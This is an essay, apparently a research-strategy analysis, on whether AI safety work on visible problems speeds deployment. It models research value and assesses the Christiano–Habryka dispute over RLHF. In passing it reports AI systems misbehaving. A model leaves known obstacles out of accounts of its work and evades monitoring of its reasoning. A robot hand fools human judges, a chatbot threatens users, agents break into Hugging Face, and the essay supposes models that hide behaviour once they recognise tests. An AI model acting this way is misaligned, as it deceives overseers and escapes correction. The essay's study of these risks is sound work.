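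1. Some of the problems that could lead to an existential catastrophe are illegible to the people who decide on deployment.
2. Those people are unlikely to allow deployment while a legible problem looks unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings forward the deployment of very powerful AI.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.

Dai concludes that, in terms of existential risk, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. If the second premise always held, somebody would have solved the legible problem by deployment anyway, and a paper that solved it early would affect only the date.

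Dai's examples of legible problems include AI systems that help terrorists build biological weapons or announce that they want to cause human extinction. The post has no examples of illegible problems because Dai expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal. Dai's later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes extreme risks from interactions between humans and AI systems, and the possibility of influencing universes much larger than our own.

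Dai argues that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then hold back until somebody does. Dai even ranks this above working directly on an illegible problem, since a solution is unlikely to get into deployed systems while decision-makers don't see why they need it. Once a problem is legible, further work on it can change from useful to harmful, so Dai advises researchers to move on. Dai suggests it may be more effective still to convince leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see.

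### Replies about legibility

One commenter distrusted any argument that condemns a good deed because others will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. That is a fair answer, but it means the argument depends on accurately predicting how leaders will respond.

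Legibility is also a matter of degree, as Dai accepts, and another commenter pointed out that trying to solve a partly visible problem is a good way to make it more visible. Papers that keep breaking companies' defences against jailbreaks could support a more cautious policy. If a developer runs Team A's method for finding hidden triggers on a finished model and finds a dozen, it will probably delay the release. If it finds none, it may release the model sooner than it would have without the test. An assessor should therefore treat evidence that a problem exists separately from a fix for it, even when both are in the same paper.

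Legible problems also tend to be easier to work on because researchers can demonstrate them in experiments. A commenter who made this point thought the best time for safety work is just before AI becomes dangerous, when the problems are visible. By that reasoning, a researcher who followed Dai's advice would leave a problem just as it became solvable. Dai also anticipated the reply that people may have to solve legible problems before they can solve less legible ones. That question is part of the dispute about RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

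Others questioned whether the illegible problems are urgent. One suggested that most of the philosophical ones could wait until people had built a powerful AI that accepts correction, but acknowledged that this raises the question of who gets to correct it. The commenter also suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason. Dai chose not to give examples, which makes that suspicion hard to answer.

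### Whether open problems hold back releases

Most of the objections concerned the second premise. One commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would push companies to deploy even if somebody had clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophic unsolved problems.

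A third critic used Carlsmith's job as the example, arguing that a poor model spec, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, would be extremely unlikely to make the company slow down. Without Carlsmith, the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast. Dai replied that "legible" could be replaced with "actually likely to gate deployment", meaning likely to hold it back. This rescues the logic, but the conclusion then applies to fewer problems, and somebody has to work out which ones.

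In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope or with how it told users about its work. This is some evidence for the second premise. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which goes through the company's safety documentation, OpenAI reports that the new model is more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. It is also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. So a visible problem delayed a release, but OpenAI didn't need to solve it completely before going ahead.

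Another release looks more like Critch's mechanism. OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would limit access to the most powerful hacking tools of GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model at the same level, to ChatGPT users on several paid plans and to outside developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) notes that Terra keeps the protections built for Astra, and that OpenAI's rules call for halting development at this level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Under those rules, OpenAI could not have released Terra without the protections. This doesn't show whether OpenAI would have followed the rules if the protections had taken another year.

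OpenAI has since proposed making this kind of condition an industry standard. Under the proposal, described in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become and raise them as safeguards improve, starting with how reliably developers can monitor a model. If companies adopted this, Dai's second premise would be close to a written rule for monitoring research.

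Nearly all of this evidence comes from one company in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it relies on the company's own explanations. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic moved the other way in February when it dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outpaced its ability to control them. Some visible problems seem to delay some releases by weeks or months, but the evidence doesn't show that companies will wait for years.

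### How the sign changes

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that conclusion. Let *g* be the chance that an open problem holds back deployment, and let *L* be the paper's lead time in months.

If companies would deploy anyway, the paper protects the deployed system for L months, and each month is worth *b* points. If they would wait for a fix, the problem is solved at deployment with or without the paper, and the paper only removes L months of preparation, each worth *c* points. So

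value = L × [(1 − g) × b − g × c].

The value is zero when g = b / (b + c), and negative when g is higher. For Team A's method, L is 8 and b is 0.5, as before. Since c is a guess, the table uses two values for it.

| Chance that the problem holds back deployment | Value if c = 0.25 | Value if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4 | +4 |
| 20% | +2.8 | +1.6 |
| 50% | +1 | −2 |
| 80% | −0.8 | −5.6 |
| 100% | −2 | −8 |

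The net value changes sign at 67% if a month of preparation is worth 0.25 points, and at 33% if it is worth one point. Two people who agree on the quality of Team A's method and on its lead could therefore disagree about whether the earlier result does any good.

An earlier fix has a mixed effect when the problem would have delayed a release for only part of the lead. Suppose hidden triggers would have held a company back for two months, roughly as long as OpenAI took to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, after which it would have released its model without a fix. Team A's paper then removes two months of preparation and protects the released model for the other six. With c = 1, its value is −2 + 3 = +1 point, the same as when g is 25%. On the 2026 evidence, most papers on visible problems probably still have positive value, but less than the discount rule gives.

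c depends on what people would do with the extra time. It is large if governments would use the time to agree on rules, or researchers would use it to solve illegible problems. If one company's delay only lets a less careful rival go first, c could be close to zero or negative. A News reports that OpenAI gave the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Counting the ordinary benefits of having better AI sooner, which Dai's argument leaves out, would lower c.

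### Sudden and gradual failures

The value of b depends partly on how AI systems fail. If failures get worse gradually as systems become more capable, almost any safety research helps, because each fix prevents some damage and people can anticipate worse failures from the ones that remain.

Failures could also come suddenly. A system might behave well until it is capable enough to recognise tests and hide what it would do outside them. In that case, fixing today's visible failures may only make the product easier to sell. For example, few people would buy a household robot that sometimes injures people. Once researchers have stopped the injuries, the company can sell it and spend the profits on a more capable robot with a dangerous failure that nobody has seen yet. If Team A's method works on today's triggers but would miss the ones that matter later, b might be 0.05 instead of 0.5. With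 c = 1, the method's value would then be negative if g exceeds about 5%.

Similar harm occurs when a problem is much harder than leaders realise. Dai's definition depends on whether the problem looks unsolved to leaders, so a paper can bring deployment forward without solving it. Small values of b are most plausible for papers that produce reassuring scores on a narrow set of tests.

### Agreement with neglectedness

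Dai's argument often favours the same topics as neglectedness does. Problems that are illegible to leaders are also more likely to be illegible to researchers and funders, so fewer people work on them. Neglectedness favours these problems because an extra paper adds more where there are few others, while Dai favours them because work on them doesn't bring deployment forward. One commenter on Dai's post called the idea an application of the logic of replaceability, but Dai's argument and neglectedness can favour different topics.

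| Problem | Do many people work on it? | Does it hold back deployment? | Priority by neglectedness | Priority by Dai's argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help build biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Low | Low or negative |
| An obscure philosophical problem about AI | No | No | High | High |
| Flattery that companies tolerate | Yes | No | Low | Positive |
| A safety test that companies insist on and only one team can build | No | Yes | High | Negative |

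In the last row, a longer lead increases the harm. Suppose the test would otherwise take five years to appear. With g at 80%, b at 0.5 and c at 1, the paper is worth 60 × (0.1 − 0.8) = −42 points. With an eight-month lead, the same result is worth −5.6 points, because replaceability limits the harm a paper can do as well as the good.

A funder who uses neglectedness as a shortcut should therefore also ask whether companies are waiting for the result. Even if they are, the estimate of −42 points assumes that extra time is worth more than protection. If the test does show when a system is safe, and leaders rely on it instead of guessing, b could be much larger than 0.5, and the paper could be one of the best things the funder pays for.

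## A worked valuation: reinforcement learning from human feedback

Between 2017 and 2020, Paul Christiano and other researchers, mostly at OpenAI, turned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into a practical way to train AI systems. They worked on it because they were worried about advanced AI, but chatbot companies turned out to need it too. Critics say the work sped up the race to build powerful AI. Defenders reply that companies would have done it eventually, which makes it less obvious why safety researchers should get credit for doing it first.

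### How the method works

RLHF has three steps. People compare some of a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher predicted rewards. If r(A) is the reward model's score for output A, the usual formula is

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

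If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Chess ratings turn a difference in points into a chance of winning in much the same way.

The reward model saves human effort. An agent learning a video game may need thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to grade, but a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons can grade all of it. With language models, training also penalises text very unlike what the original model would have written. Without the penalty, the model can learn to produce nonsense that happens to score well.

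### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

The first widely known version came from OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, spending between half an hour and five hours per task. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

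Christiano wanted to use the method on language models next. A prototype in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up, and he later said that his schedule had been too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. His colleague Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018, which published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach a model a style of writing, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarization was harder, and even after 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article.

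The next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), fixed much of this by training the human judges more carefully and using larger models. Judges preferred a feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated the work, according to the paper. To Christiano, the method seemed ready for products by then, and he left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

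OpenAI then applied RLHF to a wide range of requests from its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, followed instructions so much better that people preferred the smallest one to the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, came out at the end of November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

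### Christiano's defence

That month, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. He had never expected it to solve alignment. People can't always judge whether an answer is good, and a capable system might behave well only until it can get away with behaving badly. He wanted to work on those problems, but before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no reason to care how it might later fail. Once the basic method worked, the harder problems became worth studying, and some proposed solutions, such as debate, could build directly on it.

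Later research supports his view that having something to study is valuable. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand trained on feedback from people who saw it only in two-dimensional images. Instead of reaching for the object, the hand moved into the judges' line of sight so that it appeared to be grasping. The paper also cites a finding that people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Researchers could have predicted such failures without RLHF but could not have measured them.

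On the harm, Christiano argued that his team developed RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that companies would have developed it once it did. He thought it made little difference to profits in January 2023, because training on example answers worked nearly as well and companies had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems. He also thought it was unwise to try to delay AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want, partly because progress held back now might arrive more suddenly later.

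He conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the intervening years on methods that worked with smaller models.

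### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He also did not believe that anyone else was about to do the same. He said no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline, except Anthropic, which he left out because many of its staff came from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was more than two years, which supports his argument.

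He also thought that defenders of RLHF had changed their argument. For two years, he had been telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. They had disagreed about the obstacle, but had not said that others would do the work anyway. They had told him that their work mattered for safety because it might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that the value came from doing it early.

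Part of their disagreement was about whether ChatGPT needed RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT became popular because anyone could talk to it, so a model trained on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka thought that example answers gave companies much less control over what a chatbot said, and that previous chatbots had failed for that reason.

The InstructGPT results somewhat support Habryka's view. Ouyang and colleagues report that in 73% of comparisons, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model trained only on example answers. But the examples covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings 33,000, so a company that spent the whole budget on examples might have narrowed the gap.

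Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for threatening and insulting users. Habryka relied on another forum user's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternative to RLHF was not good enough to sell. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself more than older models that were also trained without RLHF. Neither could settle the point without knowing how Microsoft had trained it.

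### One lead time for benefits and harms

A useful rule that follows from Habryka's complaint is to use the same lead time for a paper's benefits and its harms. If another laboratory would have developed RLHF six months later, safety researchers gained only six months for follow-up work. If nobody else would have developed it for six years, safety researchers gained six years, but so did the companies.

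The same head start can still bring very different benefits and harms. In 2017, no company had a chatbot worth training with RLHF. If the method would have arrived in 2022 anyway, the early work could have given researchers a five-year head start and companies almost nothing. This is roughly Christiano's position, and it is consistent, but his concession weakens it. If most follow-up work needed models larger than GPT-3, researchers could do little with the head start either, and both the benefits and the harms would come mainly after 2022.

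A defender can also argue that companies had a substitute for RLHF that researchers lacked. If training on example answers would have made ChatGPT almost as good, RLHF did little harm, even if it arrived much earlier than it otherwise would have. People working on debate may still have needed a reward model. This is a legitimate reason to treat the harms and benefits differently if the defender names the substitute and checks whether it would also have worked for the researchers.

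A valuation should also use the same counterfactual for harms and benefits. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good without his papers. Habryka disagreed because he thought Schulman was motivated by safety and would have dropped RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it sped up commercialisation. Christiano was imagining a world without his own papers, while Habryka was imagining one in which safety-motivated researchers had collectively avoided RLHF. RLHF would have arrived later in Habryka's world, so those researchers are responsible for more harm but can also claim credit for more benefit.

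### What the numbers measure

The two men put several numbers on the harm, and these are easy to confuse because they answer different questions.

| Estimate | Whose | What would have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI arrives a few days sooner | Christiano | He had not worked on RLHF or early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 |
| Powerful AI arrives 1–4 weeks sooner | Christiano | OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
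| Powerful AI arrives 8–16 weeks sooner | Habryka | OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
| $10 billion more invested in AI | Habryka | OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |

None of these estimates is for RLHF alone. Christiano's estimate of a few days, which he called a wild guess, includes his work on training language models. He thought safety researchers' role in such training was a stronger argument against them than RLHF was. The other three estimates are for ChatGPT, which also had a new interface and a better underlying model. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF.

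Christiano at first found the $10 billion unreasonable because he was thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Habryka was counting everything, including what Google and Microsoft spend internally, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. Another commenter thought $50 billion for the major companies was more realistic. Against Habryka's total, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably willing to accept. Christiano thought this increase would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka's figure was higher because he expected the extra money to go into more dangerous research, which he guessed would make each dollar count for three to five times as much, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

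Christiano had also objected that Habryka's way of assigning effects could not be applied to every cause at once. If ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion, then OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, good graphics processors and dozens of other causes would have to be credited with large amounts too, and the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. He later withdrew part of this objection, because effect sizes do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose that 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion. The effects add up to $1,000 billion, but many of the pushes cancel out, so the typical swing is only √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion. The causes' shares of the variance, which is the square of the typical swing, do add up to 100%, and each cause accounts for 1%.

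Causes can also depend on each other. In Habryka's view, ChatGPT would have failed if either GPT-3 or RLHF had been missing, so removing either one would lose most of the same $10 billion. Their counterfactual impacts therefore add up to more than the total, as with the data set and the method that are useless separately.

Christiano's remaining objection was about replaceability. He suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. The public had underestimated language models, and he expected people to notice the mistake at the latest when GPT-4 was released, less than four months after ChatGPT. If he was right, ChatGPT moved most of the $10 billion forward by a few months.

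### Who else would have done it

Much of RLHF existed before 2017. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits two groups with independently introducing learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. The 2017 paper says it follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014. Its main contribution was to make the approach work with deep neural networks, on robots with dozens of moving parts instead of four. The reward model also had commercial precursors. Stiennon and colleagues trace theirs to methods for ranking search results, some of which learned from users' clicks.

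Other researchers were moving towards language at the same time. Some had used human ratings as a reward for machine translation by 2018 and for dialogue by 2019, and OpenAI's penalty for straying from the original model came from the dialogue work. The closest rival paper, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* by Böhm, Gao and colleagues at universities in Germany and Israel, appeared in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's. They trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a system whose summaries people rated higher than those of the best existing systems. Ziegler and colleagues call it concurrent work.

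For the result "a summariser trained on a learned human reward", the lead is therefore less than a month. But OpenAI also fine-tuned an entire large language model and collected 60,000 comparisons, whereas Böhm and colleagues kept their language model fixed, partly because they had so little data. To compete with the 2020 paper, a group needed large models and a big budget for human judges, and few groups had both. Böhm's work shows that the idea was available, but gives little evidence of how soon anyone else would have applied it at that scale.

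Critch thought the whole field of preference learning was replaceable, mainly because advertisers had always needed to learn what people want. In 2020 he scored its neglect at only 1 out of 10, falling to 0 by 2030. Only the application to reinforcement learning was new, and he thought that was because reinforcement learning had only recently become popular. If another kind of learning replaced reinforcement learning, he expected preference learning to be applied to it soon afterwards.

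Critch wrote two years before ChatGPT, so hindsight can't explain his confidence. But advertising companies had the motive and the money to build an RLHF pipeline, and according to Habryka none of them had one by January 2023, so their work on predicting ad clicks evidently did not lead quickly to training a chatbot.

Later events fit Christiano's view better. According to Casper and colleagues, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat both used RLHF by July 2023, as did GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Google and Meta had therefore adopted it within eight months of ChatGPT's release, once there was an obvious commercial reason to. But they could read OpenAI's papers, so their speed is much better evidence of how easy RLHF was to copy than of how easy it was to invent. Casper and colleagues also credit the 2017 paper with a key role in turning deep reinforcement learning researchers towards human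 feedback. If that is right, the work of some apparent rivals was part of the paper's impact.

RLHF may also look inevitable because it succeeded. One forum commenter recalled that a decade earlier, people had despaired of writing human values into a reward function. The commenter saw it as progress that everyone now expected companies to learn those values from feedback.

Two later methods don't show what would have existed without RLHF, because both followed InstructGPT and responded to it. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote criticisms of summaries, and the model learned from versions improved in response. With only 100 samples of feedback, its summaries beat human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT's. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a model learns from people's comparisons without reinforcement learning, which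 the paper describes as a major practical challenge with large language models. These methods do suggest that RLHF's reinforcement learning step might not stay useful for long, which lowers the RLHF paper's value as any other decay in usefulness would. Collecting comparisons may stay useful for longer, since *Direct Preference Optimization* still needs them.

### A short, a middle and a long lead

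I start from the 2020 summarisation paper because Christiano thought the method seemed ready for products by then. Suppose that without the work of 2017 to 2020, some other group would have had a constant chance each year of producing an equally good method. The short case is a median lead of six months, which would fit Critch's scores. The middle case is 21 months, the earlier estimate for robustness papers from 2019. The long case is 6.6 years, which corresponds to a 10% chance each year. ChatGPT came out 27 months after the paper. The chance that no other group would have had an equivalent method by then is 4% in the short case, 41% in the middle case and 79% in the long case.

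We can compare the gains and losses from having RLHF earlier by measuring both in weeks of the whole safety field's work. If powerful AI arrives a week sooner, the field loses a week. Having RLHF earlier helps only the people who build on it. If they are a fifth of the field and RLHF makes their work 10% more useful, having it a year earlier is worth 2% of a year of the whole field's work, or about one week.

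Christiano estimated the loss from ChatGPT at 1–4 weeks, with a midpoint of 2.5. He thought example answers would have done almost as well, so the calculation assigns a tenth of the midpoint to RLHF, or 0.25 weeks. Assigning RLHF half of Habryka's 12-week midpoint gives 6 weeks. Either loss counts only if nobody else would have had an equivalent method, so with the middle lead Habryka's figure becomes 0.41 × 6, or about 2.5 weeks.

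The table gives the net value in weeks of the whole field's work, counting any lead longer than ten years as ten. The last two columns apply if follow-up work could not begin until the end of 2022, when larger models were available.

| Median lead | Follow-up from 2020, Christiano's loss | Follow-up from 2020, Habryka's loss | Follow-up from end of 2022, Christiano's loss | Follow-up from end of 2022, Habryka's loss |
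|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | +0.7 | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 21 months | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.9 | −1.4 |
| 6.6 years | +6.2 | +1.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 |

No column changes sign as the lead grows. The two men spent much of their argument on who else would have developed RLHF, but that affects only how much the work mattered, not whether it was good. This result depends on using the same lead time for gains and losses. With Habryka's loss and follow-up from 2020, a defender who uses the long lead for gains and the short one for losses gets +6.2 weeks, and a critic who does the reverse gets −4.0. Using one lead time for both gives between +0.1 and +1.7 weeks.

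The estimated loss from ChatGPT changes the result more than any other figure on which Christiano and Habryka differ. In the middle row, using Habryka's estimate of the loss instead of Christiano's lowers the result by 2.4 weeks, whereas delaying follow-up work until the end of 2022 lowers it by about 1.5. Habryka's worries about extra competitors and weaker regulation would make the loss larger than his estimate in weeks. Christiano's belief that most useful safety work will happen when AI is close to being dangerous would also make it larger, because a week lost then matters more than a week gained in 2020. Christiano also expects that delayed progress would partly catch up later, which makes the loss smaller.

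The most important assumption is how much RLHF improved the work that followed it, and neither of them gave a number for this. If a year's lead is worth 10% of a year of the field's work instead of 2%, the worst entry in the table rises from −1.4 to +2.7, with the break-even point at about 5%. An assessor would therefore learn more by asking people who work on debate and similar methods what they could have done without RLHF than by refining the estimate of ChatGPT's effect on investment.
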